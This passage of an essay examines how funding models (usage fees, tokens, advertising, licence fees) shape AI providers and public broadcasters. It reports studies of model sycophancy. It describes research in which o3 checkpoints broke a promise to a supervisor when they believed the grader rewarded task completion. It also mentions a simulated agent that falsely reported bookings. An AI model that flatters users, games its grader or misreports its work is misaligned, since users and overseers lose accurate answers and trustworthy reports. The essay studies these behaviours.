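The GPT-4o case fits a popular explanation of sycophancy, that models flatter us because we reward them for it during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three models whose developers publish a saved version from each stage of training. The first test checks whether a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user objects. The second asks the model to choose between two opinions after the user has revealed their own, so a neutral model would side with the user half the time. The third checks whether a model giving personal advice protects the user's self-image when it should be direct.

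| Test | Model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
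| | OLMo 3 | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its later score. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a percentage point.

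Much of the sycophancy seems to come from the example answers used in instruction tuning, which outnumber the preference examples by between 7 and 43 to 1 in the three models. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers. In each model, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly were instruction datasets. Many of the highest-scoring datasets involved invented personas and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". Some of the tendency predates instruction tuning, since the base models, trained only on general text, sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time.

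This is strong evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out usage-based funding as a cause. OLMo's opinion score still rose from 79.6% to 93.5% after instruction tuning. Most of that increase, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, which rewards answers that can be checked. It is unclear why such training would make a model agree with people about politics and philosophy, but the result shows that a model can become much more sycophantic late in training.

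Developers also curated the preference data for these models rather than collecting ratings from ordinary users. For OLMo 3, they paired 125,000 answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a tiny one and treated the large model's answer as the better of the two. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs. A provider that trained on live user ratings could therefore get a different result from the one Yang and colleagues found.

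Flattery could also reach a public model indirectly, through its training data. Many of the example answers used in instruction tuning were written by commercial models that had been through preference training. If their makers tuned them partly to please users, a public provider's model could learn this tendency from the answers, even if the provider has a fixed grant and no usage target. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this, but they found that a collection of human preferences from Stanford triggered the sycophancy pattern less than either kind of training data, which is slight evidence against this route.

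In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of preference training on the same model. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly, then told the models their answers were wrong. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in. The two studies' results are similar for Tülu but very different for OLMo, perhaps because Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful objections. OLMo already gave in to those about 60% of the time after instruction tuning, which left less room for an increase.

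OLMo's jump came from the choice of models that wrote the answers. The large Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo learned that difference along with the difference in quality. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that training favoured the tiny model's answers, the rate dropped to 0.6%. Nobody could have spotted this by reading the data, because only 11 conversations in the whole set involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly helped.

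So a technical decision unrelated to users or revenue more than doubled one kind of sycophancy. An auditor who compared a usage-funded model with a grant-funded one without accounting for how each lab made its training data could easily blame the funding formula for an effect caused by the training data.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained on ratings might learn something narrow, such as a warm tone, but it might also learn to work out who is scoring it and give them what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for the second behavior in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, using versions saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

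A model trying to please its grader behaves the same as a model trying to do the right thing, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They made two copies of each saved version and trained both on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders care about honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both then faced a coding job that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

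A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The gap also grew on average across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. The late versions favoured the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders. Training changed the models' choices much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

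This doesn't show that o3 would flatter anyone. The grader in these documents was a program that scores code, and in some tests the model sided with it against the users. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But if user ratings made up a large part of a model's reward and the model acquired the same habit, it would have a general reason to seek approval, including in situations its developers never thought to test. No experiment has yet covered that case.

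The 9% figure suggests how a provider might use this habit to its advantage. The late version mostly kept its promise when it predicted that honesty would score well. A lab that rewards candour could therefore get a candid model, even if the model is candid only to raise its score. This works only on questions where the grader can recognise candour, because on others the model can score just as well by merely appearing candid.

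### Apertus and the feedback from Lumo

Public providers have mostly avoided these problems because they had few users to learn from. That changed for Apertus in September 2026, when it became available in Proton's assistant Lumo. Chats in Lumo stay encrypted, but users can send anonymised feedback on an answer, which Proton may share with the Apertus researchers. Anchisi reports that this gives the researchers access to feedback from millions of consenting Lumo users.

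The researchers want real-world feedback because the leading companies already have it. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, calls it "the one ingredient that open models have been missing". His colleague Martin Jaggi hopes it will show where the model could be more useful and robust. Discussing the competition, Proton's head of AI, Eamonn Maguire, says that a European AI has to be good enough for people to actually use.

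None of this depends on a usage-based formula. Apertus relies mainly on research money and allocated computing time, and its developers still want user ratings. A lab's wish to be useful and keep up with commercial rivals can push it in the same direction as a payment per user. A usage formula would strengthen a motive the team already has.

Ratings may also be the wrong way to fix some of Apertus's weaknesses. Swissinfo reports that its largest original model is well behind similar open-weight models in programming, mathematics and reasoning. A program can check many answers in those fields more reliably than a user can. Feedback should help more with clumsy wording, poor translations into Romansh, and answers that are correct but don't help the person who asked.

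The raters will also be an unusual group. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) explains that Apertus is one of the models users can select in Lumo, and that feedback is voluntary. The ratings will therefore come from people who picked a Swiss research model in a privacy-focused app and then chose to rate it. Their tastes may differ a lot from those of the Swiss public, who pay for the model.

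The stated purpose of the feedback is to support the model's further development, which could mean reading complaints or training on the ratings. If researchers treat a thumbs-down as a report of a possible fault, someone can check the answer and leave it alone if it was right but unwelcome. If they use the rating directly as a reward, the model learns to avoid unwelcome answers. Having a person review the ratings first is slow, but it is probably the most important safeguard.

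If the team does train on ratings, it could train two versions of the next model, identical except that only one uses the Lumo feedback, and publish how sycophantic each one is. This would take some computing time and provide a measurement missing from all the research described so far. Outsiders could check the results because Apertus publishes its weights and methods.

Such a comparison would need tests based on the kinds of conversation that people rate, including conversations with simulated users who are lonely, gullible or in trouble. Lumo's privacy protections make this harder, because researchers who receive only anonymised feedback can't easily tell whether the model treats one group of people differently. The model can still learn to do so from clues in what people write, even when their names are removed.

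Apertus also has less room for error than OpenAI had. Proton could switch Lumo back to an older version in a day or two, but anyone who had downloaded the new weights would still have them, so most of the protection for an open model has to come before release. It would help if someone who isn't responsible for user numbers could stop a launch. The chatbot's operator can also add its own protections. Alpha Chat, the experimental chatbot built on Apertus, shows people how much time they have spent on it, according to the EPFL AI Center. An operator paid for every extra minute probably wouldn't offer that.

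### How much a usage formula would add

The effect of paying for usage depends mostly on what the provider does with its users' ratings. A lab that had a usage target but kept training on curated data would probably produce about the same model as before. In the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the largest increase from curated preference training was 7.2 points, and the average was close to zero. A usage target could still influence which version the lab released, but if the versions are similar, that choice can't change the model much.

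A lab that put live ratings into the reward and had no test for candour could expect a larger increase in flattery. GPT-4o suggests that the increase might be big enough for people to notice within days. There is no good estimate of its size, and the usual tests may not provide one. The three final models already side with the user's opinion at least 91% of the time, so that score can rise by at most nine points however the lab is funded. Tests of whether a model sticks to a correct answer leave more room to measure an increase, since the final models give way in 43% to 68% of cases.

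A usage formula would probably matter less to the average user than the choice of instruction data. It could matter much more to a small number of vulnerable users, because live ratings might teach a model to seek them out, which nothing in the curated data does. The estimate for vulnerable users rests on simulations.

The balance could also shift as labs improve. Suppose a public provider cleaned up its instruction data and produced a model that sided with its users only 60% of the time. People used to agreement might rate it poorly or go elsewhere. The provider could tolerate that under a fixed grant, but under a usage formula it would lose money as long as the model stayed candid.

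## What do fees per query, subscriptions and advertising reward?

Some advocates of public AI want usage to pay for it. In *Expanding Access to Public AI Models*, Brandon Jackson (2024), a leader of the advocacy group Public AI Network, recommended building institutions that "depend on usage to fund operating revenue". He was responding to a gap left by private labs and public research projects. Private labs have revenue but, in his view, spend too little of it on maintenance and social value, while public research projects give their models away and then need the state to pay for everything.

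An organization that earns more when more people use it has to find out why others stay away. The London Underground once had spare capacity in the evenings, so it advertised nights out in town and walks in the country. Jackson also cites the BBC's early fee income, which rose with radio sales. Income from many users can help pay for serving people the market neglects, as city customers' bills helped pay for power lines to remote American farms. In AI, those people might be speakers of languages that commercial models handle badly. In the recorded talk, which Aspen Digital published, Jackson proposes selling AI at its "true price", which would cover computing and help pay for continuous auditing and for the libraries, datasets and scientists that models depend on.

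The comparison with older utilities is weakest when it comes to a model's values. The Underground could sell more journeys without changing its trains, and a water company can't change its water to make people need more of it. A chatbot's answers are the product and also what brings people back, so a provider that needs more usage can get it by changing what the model says. Jackson's example of a harmful private utility is social media, which he accuses of getting people addicted to feeds. Those companies also depend on usage, through advertising. Jackson objects mainly that they don't reinvest in society, but a provider that promised to do so would still earn its money from usage.

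### The Public AI Inference Utility's mix

Donated computing and "advertising subsidies" initially supported free access to the Public AI Inference Utility, which serves Apertus and SEA-LION, according to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025). The team hoped that states and institutions would provide long-term stability. It was also testing "Plus" and "Pro" tiers, which people might earn by contributing data, possibly alongside ordinary subscriptions. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work on the Utility, warn that users of free commercial AI often exchange their data for access without knowing it. A contributor tier would at least make that exchange voluntary.

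Donated computing doesn't reward extra use, because each query uses up part of the donation. The Utility therefore has a reason to keep answers short and limit heavy users. In a comment under the launch announcement by Hugging Face (2025), a platform for sharing models, a co-author wrote that access was free for up to 20 requests a minute.

Donors may still influence the service. Public AI's newsletter lists Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among the partners supplying computing. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* is a promotional post by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, who are staff of AWS and Intel and the Utility's founder. They mention that an AWS product, Bedrock Guardrails, blocks prohibited topics in every request. Some refusals may therefore come from this filter and not from Apertus. They don't say who chose the topics, and the Utility may well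 have set them without input from AWS.

The Utility was still running in July 2026, when Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) offered the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 without a login. Its current income is harder to establish. In late October, the comparison site Artificial Analysis listed the Utility's price for an Apertus model as $0.11 per million tokens, although the team had called the service free a year earlier. This could be a real charge or a list price that few pay. The Utility names Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as its funders and asks for donations. It is unclear whether the Utility has sold any advertising or received the state money it hoped for.

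By default, the Utility doesn't use conversations for training, so a rise in traffic wouldn't alter Apertus's weights. But if the Utility needed more users, it might change the system prompts, which it sets separately for Switzerland and Singapore.

### One answer at two lengths

Providers can charge for the same service by the token, the query, the month or the finished task. Internet2, a technology consortium of American universities, reports that some AI companies are moving from flat subscriptions to token charges, and that universities worry about unexpected bills. Some universities sell tokens themselves. The University of Tartu, a public university in Estonia, charges €0.30 per million input tokens and €1.20 per million output tokens for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (*OpenAI-compatible LLM API with access to chat, transcription, and embedding models*).

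Suppose someone pastes in a 1,000-token letter from the tax office and asks what it requires. One answer takes 200 tokens, while another takes 800 to give the same information because it restates the question and ends with offers of further help. The letter costs €0.0003 to process either way. The short answer adds €0.00024 and the long one €0.00096, so the total bills are €0.00054 and €0.00126.

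The table compares what a provider would earn from a million such answers under token billing and under a fee of €0.001 per query, if computing costs 90% of Tartu's token price. Both the fee and the 90% figure are invented.

| Charge | Income from short answers | Income from long answers | Surplus from short answers | Surplus from long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the token | €540 | €1,260 | €54 | €126 |
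| By the query | €1,000 | €1,000 | €514 | −€134 |

Token billing rewards padding only when the price is higher than the cost of computing. If the two were equal, longer answers would bring in more revenue but no more profit. Jackson's "true price" is deliberately higher than the cost of computing, so it would make padding profitable.

Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model wrote 3,000 tokens of steps before the 200-token answer, a provider that billed the steps as output would charge €0.00414, nearly eight times the original price. A customer who sees only the answer can't tell whether the steps were necessary. Apertus 1.5 has an optional thinking mode, so a public provider could face this problem in practice.

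Economists have started to study how companies should sell tokens. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes one recent model in which the seller offers a menu of token budgets and another in which it caps how much each customer can use. These models help explain how much service a company will sell to each customer. The tax letter raises a different problem because the extra 600 tokens provide no extra service.

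### Queries, subscriptions and finished tasks

A provider paid per query earns nothing extra for longer answers, but it earns more when users return. It therefore profits most from brief answers that leave users with more to ask.

Under a flat subscription, the most profitable customer is one who rarely logs in and never cancels. The provider therefore has little reason to prolong a conversation, and in the example above the long answers would cost it €648 more. But it needs subscribers to renew, so it has a reason to satisfy the people who already pay. If most subscribers to a public model were programmers, improving its Romansh would do little for the provider's income, however much it mattered to the model's public purpose. Subscribers may also renew because they enjoy being agreed with.

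Payment for finished tasks comes closest to rewarding what a payer wants, if somebody can tell whether the task is finished. Suppose a cheap model costs the provider 1 cent per answer and passes the payer's tests 60% of the time, while a more accurate one costs 2 cents and passes 90% of the time. The payer can test the answers but can't see which model the provider uses. With a flat fee per answer, the provider would make more money by using the cheap model.

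If the payer instead gives *p* cents for each pass, the careful model is at least as profitable when

0.9*p* − 2 ≥ 0.6*p* − 1.

The payment must therefore be at least 3.33 cents per pass. On average, the payer spends 3 cents per answer for work that costs 2, and the extra cent is needed because the payer can't see what the provider does. With a stricter test that the cheap model passes only 40% of the time, 2.22 cents per pass is enough, and the average cost falls to 2 cents. A funder could save money by paying for better tests.

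The multitask problem remains, because the provider is paid only for quality that the test can detect. A provider paid by the task would favour work with a clear pass mark, such as code that has to run, and would prefer easy cases unless the payer paid more for hard ones. Letting users decide whether a task is finished would again reward models for falsely reporting success, as with the simulated travel agent that learned to report bookings it hadn't made.

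### Advertisements beside an answer and inside it

Advertisers pay the provider for users' attention, for a recommendation, or for both. Only selling recommendations requires the provider to change the model's answers. Ji and colleagues report that advertising in ChatGPT had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by the end of August 2026. OpenAI states that the advertisements don't influence the answers.

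*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep advertising separate from the model's answer. The model first writes an answer without any advertising. Advertisers have already submitted finished advertisements and bid on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines. The system estimates which categories suit each gap in the answer, runs an auction and inserts the winning advertisements without reordering the model's sentences. Because the advertisements exist in advance, the operator can screen and label each one, and advertisers never need to see the user's question.

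This design stops advertisers from altering individual answers, but advertising might still shape the model over time. A longer answer has more gaps to sell to advertisers, and a question about hotels attracts more bidders than one about grief. If a provider used advertising income to choose between versions of its model, it could end up with one that writes at length and steers conversations towards shopping. This is an inference from the payment rule, and it would apply to a public provider as much as to a company.

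*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes selling advertisers influence over what a model writes in its answers. The method starts with fill-in-the-blank sentences that a particular brand name naturally completes. It then finds the neurons, or units inside the model, that most increase the probability of that name without doing the same for competitors. The system amplifies those neurons while the model writes an answer. Advertisers choose from a menu of prices, and a higher price buys more neurons. In the experiments, amplifying more neurons made the brand more prominent in the answers.

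The reader sees no boundary between the advertisement and the advice. The model's recommendations have changed, so its values have changed in the sense used here, even though nobody has retrained it. Yun and colleagues try to protect users by having the auction maximise revenue plus a score for answer quality. Another language model estimates whether the answer is still helpful, coherent and responsive. But a well-written recommendation of the second-best hotel could score highly unless that model has the information to identify the best one.

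These experiments show that an operator could sell recommendations in this way, but not that any existing assistant favours its sponsors. The method is particularly relevant to open models such as Apertus, because anyone who hosts the weights can amplify the model's neurons. An auditor who tested only the published weights would miss the change, so the audit would have to cover the service that people use.

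Labelling advertisements is the obvious protection, but it can cost the provider money. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked for made them trust the AI less, because the AI seemed less neutral. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to recognise advertisements blended into an answer. In their own survey of 48 people, 31 found advertising in AI answers unacceptable and only two found it acceptable. The sample is tiny, but if most users feel this way, a provider that depends on advertising has a reason to make the advertisements hard to notice.

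### Free and paid versions of one service

A provider that sells both advertising and subscriptions also has to decide how good the free version should be. Ji and colleagues study this with a model of a monopoly that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan. Users differ in how much they value quality, and the company can't tell them apart. If it improves a cheap plan, some users of expensive plans will switch down. The company therefore values serving a user at

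*v*(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ).

Here θ is how much the user values quality, *F*(θ) is the share of users who value it less, and *f*(θ) measures how many users are close to θ. The fraction represents the income the company risks losing from everyone who values quality more. If users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes 2θ − 1, which is negative for users whose θ is below 0.5. With subscriptions alone, the company would therefore offer nothing useful to half of the users, although almost all of them would value the service.

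Advertising can make some of these people worth serving, but the middle plans, which carry some advertising, get worse. Premium users then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for users overall than either a ban or no limit, because some of the revenue pays for quality.

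A public provider doesn't have to maximise profit, so it could serve everyone it can afford to. But if the Utility came to rely on a "Plus" tier, every improvement to its free service would give subscribers less reason to pay. Jackson wants usage income to help speakers of neglected languages, who might then be left with the weaker free version.

### A share for the newspapers

In the Netherlands, the suppliers of training data may also get a share of a public model's income. GPT-NL is a Dutch model from the research organisation TNO, the education and research network SURF and the national forensic institute. Commercial publishers supplied archives from more than 30 news titles. In *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), TNO promises them "appropriate remuneration" when the model is released but gives no figure. According to Wolters Kluwer's essay *GPT-NL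 respects copyright*, also published on the policy group Open Future's site, the publishers receive nothing in advance and share 50% of the income from licensing the model. Their share goes into a pool, which is divided among them using a usage-based formula.

The sums may be small. If licences brought in €1 million a year, the publishers would share €500,000, an average of less than €17,000 per title. According to the essay, GPT-NL probably can't compete well enough to earn much, and the journalists who wrote the articles may receive nothing. The essay argues instead for a levy on the income of all commercial models trained on publicly available material.

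Still, the arrangement gives publishers a reason to care about what the model does. They can also join a Content Board, which TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes as a consortium of data suppliers that share the aim of a successful model. Publishers gain from licence sales, but they could lose far more than they earn if the model answered questions about the news well enough to replace a newspaper. They might therefore prefer a model that summarises and simplifies documents, which is what GPT-NL's developers are building. There is no sign that the publishers asked for this, and the project began two years before their agreement.

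The influence of paying customers is easier to see. In early 2026, TNO was starting studies with five organisations and hoped to reach ten, including ministries and large financial institutions. Participants get early access and help improving their own applications. One project tests GPT-NL in Gem, a chatbot that almost 30 Dutch municipalities use and that held nearly 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another tests it in a tool that helps officials write clearer letters.

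These customers are probably better judges than people rating a chat about their own lives, because an official can check a letter against the rules. But their interests can differ from the public's. A government department might be happy with a model that explains the department's decisions clearly, but less happy with one that readily tells people how to appeal them.

### When the state pays for each use

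Hardly anyone paying by the query would notice the cost of one padded answer, but a business that bought a million of them would, and it could switch to another provider. If a ministry paid for every query instead, users would never see a bill and would have no reason to economise. The ministry would get the bill without seeing the private conversations behind it.

Hospitals can be in a similar position. As Jackson notes, patients of Britain's National Health Service pay nothing at the point of use. When a health service pays hospitals a set price for each case, a hospital gains by treating more patients and by spending less on each one. A fee per query gives an AI provider the same two incentives. In Britain, a separate body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, weighs the costs and benefits of treatments, so hospitals don't decide alone what is worth paying for.

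The comparison probably understates the risk of excessive AI use. Few people go to hospital for enjoyment, and a doctor usually decides whether they need an operation. Nobody has to approve a conversation with a chatbot, and the provider can make it more enjoyable. However, a ministry can do things an individual user can't, such as auditing token counts, testing the service with its own questions, and refusing to pay beyond a fixed number of queries.

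## What did licence fees do to public broadcasters?

A licence fee avoids the problem with per-query funding because households pay the same amount however much they use the service. Public broadcasters have relied on such fees for about a century, and their record is the closest thing to evidence of how a licence fee might affect an AI provider.

A British household needs a television licence, which costs £180 a year, to watch or record live television on any channel or to watch programmes on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service. Most of the money goes to the BBC. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Licence to change* (2022) puts the BBC's income from the fee at £3.75 billion in 2021, about three-quarters of its total income.

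If a drama loses a million viewers, a commercial channel has less attention to sell to advertisers. The BBC loses only the £180 licence fee from each household that gives up live television and iPlayer altogether. Hardly anyone does that over one drama, so the BBC can make programmes that few people watch. It still has to offer every household something of value over the years, because a household that gets nothing may eventually leave.

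Some of this income has little to do with the BBC's own programmes. A household that watches only live football on a commercial channel has to pay, while one that listens to BBC radio all day and reads the BBC's website does not. If people move from live television to Netflix, the BBC loses money even if their opinion of the BBC has not changed.

### Radio sales and reach

Jackson's case for usage income rested partly on the BBC's early years, when each new radio household meant another licence. By extension, the fee may have given the BBC a reason to get a radio into every home and, once nearly every home had one, a reason to keep households listening so that they would go on accepting the charge.

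It is hard to test whether the licence fee led the BBC to promote radios, because the BBC had another reason to do so. Radio manufacturers founded the original British Broadcasting Company in 1922, and they wanted to sell sets no matter who paid for the programmes. Radio also spread quickly in the United States, which had no licence fee. The growth in British radio ownership is therefore weak evidence of the fee's effect.

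There is better evidence for the second part. The BBC's *Licence Fee Trust Statement 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of British adults use the BBC each month and 81% each week, and in the same passage thanks audiences for remaining committed to the fee. The BBC also buys popular foreign programmes that commercial channels would be glad to show, such as *Suits* and *Scooby-Doo*, as one would expect from a broadcaster that wants every household to find something to watch.

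But the BBC might behave this way under any funding formula. Its royal charter requires it to serve "all audiences" and to inform, educate and entertain them. Its spending also doesn't closely follow which services require a licence. In 2020–21 it spent £474 million on radio, which anyone can hear without one. A broadcaster interested only in selling licences would have moved much of that money to iPlayer, which requires one. Radio may still help sustain the fee by earning goodwill, so the spending is consistent with both a sense of duty and a wish for public support.

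If the BBC does pursue reach to protect the fee, it isn't working very well. The number of licences in force has fallen from about 25.9 million in 2019–20 to 23.3 million now. At today's price, the missing 2.6 million would bring in £468 million a year. Politicians often contrast the 94% of adults who use the BBC with the 80% of households that pay for it. The gap is partly an artefact, because one figure counts adults and the other counts households, and because some people without a licence use only the radio or the website, which don't require one.

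### A smaller income and an undecided government

The BBC's licence income is about a quarter lower in real terms than when the current charter began in 2017. The director-general, Matt Brittin, put the loss over the past decade at £1.2 billion to £1.3 billion (Moss, 2026, *BBC licence fee costs should reduce and cover more than TV*). That is consistent with a fall of about a quarter if current fee income is about £4 billion, the figure in *A progressive way to pay for the BBC* (Kellner, 2026).

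The BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027. In December 2025, the government opened its review of the charter with a Green Paper, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Britain's Story* (2025). In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs in July that the government wanted to keep a reformed licence fee. The government had ruled out general taxation because of the risk of political interference, a new household tax because of the cost of living, and a levy on streaming companies because they might invest less in Britain. Nandy also opposed advertising, partly because it would take money from other broadcasters and partly because "the incentive is to chase ratings". She therefore thinks that how a broadcaster is paid can change what it makes, though she offered this as a judgement and cited no study.

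The BBC, which had previously defended the licence fee, replied in March 2026 that its funding model was unsustainable and that it was open to others, according to the trade site informitv. It wanted more households to pay, with each paying less. It also objected to its charter expiring every ten years, which it said threatens its right to exist.

The MPs' committee largely agreed in a report that the press covered on 1 October. According to Moss, the committee called the current fee "outdated and no longer fit for purpose" and wanted to separate it from the television set, reduce its price and make the charter permanent. It thought a household levy would be difficult to introduce but that the government shouldn't have ruled one out entirely. *A blueprint for permanent decline*, a response from the campaign group Media Reform Coalition, had similarly criticised the Green Paper for refusing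 to consider other kinds of public funding.

In early December 2026, ministers still hadn't decided how to fund the BBC. One proposal would make Netflix and Disney+ subscribers buy a television licence even if they never watch live television. *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (Hibbs, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 people signed a petition against it. *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC's funding fix?* (Timson, 2026) reports that the cabinet was divided, that the Trump administration objected on behalf of American companies, and that a household levy was "back on the table". On 4 December, an *Open letter on BBC funding* (2026) urged the government to choose a levy. Officials hoped to settle a White Paper, which sets out the government's firm proposals, by the end of the year.

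These options would give the BBC different incentives. The streaming proposal would earn it more whenever somebody subscribed to Netflix, while a levy would raise the same amount from a household that never used the BBC. Kellner favours adding the charge to council tax, the local property tax, and calculates that a flat rate of £143 a year would raise as much as the current £180 fee. Only 4% of households evade council tax, compared with 12% for the licence fee. But households could no longer save money by giving up live television, so the BBC would lose nothing directly by disappointing them. Anyone who disliked its programmes would have to complain to the BBC, a politician or a court.

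### Settlements with ministers

Ministers set the BBC's licence fee in periodic settlements, which have affected how much money it has and what it must pay for. Nandy told the MPs that earlier governments had frozen the fee more often than not over roughly the past 15 years, and that the BBC had taken on many obligations without extra money. The Lords committee notes that governments have sometimes used the fee for other purposes, such as the switch to digital television and the spread of fast broadband. The fee also helps to pay for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. Less money means fewer or cheaper programmes, and according to the open letter, the falling number of payers has led to recent service cuts.

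It is hard to find convincing measurements of whether settlements have changed the tone of BBC news. The Lords committee reasonably warned that funding the BBC by government grant would risk its editorial independence, but Britain didn't adopt that model for the BBC's main services. The licence fee also leaves ministers with a good deal of power, since they set the price and write the charter. An editor who wanted to avoid trouble before a settlement would therefore have a reason to avoid offending them.

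To find out whether editors do this, a researcher could compare how the BBC and ITV News, which doesn't depend on the fee, covered the government in the months before and after each settlement. If the BBC became gentler beforehand and ITV did not, the settlement would be a likely cause. But settlements often follow elections, which also change the news, so their effect would be hard to isolate. The next charter may allow a cleaner test if the government separates the fee from the television set in 2028. Researchers could then check whether the BBC commissions different programmes once its income no longer depends on live viewing.

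*Culture, Media and Sport Select Committee Inquiry* (2026), a submission from the listeners' charity Voice of the Listener & Viewer, proposes an independent commission to recommend the level of the licence fee and so reduce ministers' influence over funding. Germany has had such a commission for decades.

### How Germany sets its fee

German households pay €18.36 a month, whether or not they own a television, to fund the public broadcasters ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio. *Federal Constitutional Court rules on Saxony-Anhalt’s blocking of the public broadcasting fee* (Ukrow, 2021) traces the procedure for setting the charge to a 1994 Federal Constitutional Court decision.

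First, the broadcasters decide what programmes they want to make and submit the cost. Second, an independent commission known by its German initials, KEF, checks whether those plans fall within the broadcasters' legal remit and are budgeted economically. It can reduce the sum, but it doesn't judge the quality of the programmes. It then proposes a monthly fee. Third, the governments and parliaments of the 16 states decide the fee based on that proposal. All 16 parliaments have to agree to any change.

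The commission can reduce the broadcasters' funding requests. In its February 2026 report, it cut €1.275 billion from their stated needs, equivalent to about 3% of the €42.01 billion of spending it expected for 2025 to 2028. Schmitz-Berndt (2026) explains in *KEF recommends significantly lower licence fee increase* that the commission also lowered an earlier proposal of €18.94 a month to €18.64, mainly because it expected more income, partly from an increase in registered homes. Growth in the number of homes can therefore lower the German fee, but a programme's popularity has no direct effect on it.

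This removes most of the reward for ratings. But a broadcaster that asks for more money may get more, so it has a reason to plan generously and to describe every plan as essential. The commission exists partly to counter this incentive.

| Commission's proposal | Planned start | Response of the states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the fee from €17.50 to €18.36 | January 2021 | 15 approved; Saxony-Anhalt did not | The Constitutional Court applied the rise from 20 July 2021 |
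| Raise it to €18.94 | January 2025 | Refused | ARD and ZDF went to court; judgment expected in early 2027 |
| Raise it to €18.64 instead | January 2027 | Not implemented so far | The fee stays at €18.36 for now |

### When the courts intervene

Saxony-Anhalt blocked the first of these increases by not approving it before the end of 2020. It said it had spent years trying without success to persuade the other states to reform public broadcasting. The Constitutional Court ruled in July 2021 that the state had violated the broadcasters' constitutional freedom.

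The court reasoned that freedom of broadcasting includes a right to adequate funding. The states share the duty to provide it, and because a change needs all 16 of them, any one state can block adequate funding. One state therefore can't depart from the commission's assessment alone, and certainly not without a tenable reason. Saxony-Anhalt's reason failed because legislators may not use the fee to pursue structural reforms or reduce the range of programmes. They have to do that openly, through broadcasting law. The court also thought that filter bubbles and deepfakes made public broadcasters more important as a source of carefully researched, unsensational information.

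This is a stronger protection than the BBC has, but it is slow. In 2024 the commission recommended a fee of €18.94 a month, an increase of 58 cents per household. The states refused again, citing the broadcasters' large reserves and reforms still under way. ARD and ZDF complained to the Constitutional Court in November 2024, and the court heard the case in June 2026. It has postponed its judgment for the second time, to the first quarter of 2027, according to SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026). The states have also failed to agree on a simpler system in which an increase would take effect unless enough of them objected.

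The new judgment could clarify how strong the protection is. Large reserves might be a legitimate reason to keep the fee down, since a broadcaster with savings may not need more money. Keeping it down while waiting for reforms looks closer to what the court rejected in 2021. Even if the broadcasters win, they will have planned two years of programmes without the extra money.

Another case began with a woman who refused to pay the fee, arguing that public broadcasters offered no diversity and served as an instrument of state power over public opinion. Bavaria's highest administrative court had told her that the quality of the programmes was irrelevant, since the fee paid for the opportunity to use them. In October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court disagreed. Under its test, the fee becomes unconstitutional only if the whole output of all the public broadcasters, including radio and online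 services, grossly fails to offer diverse and balanced content over a long period (Meese 2025, *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*).

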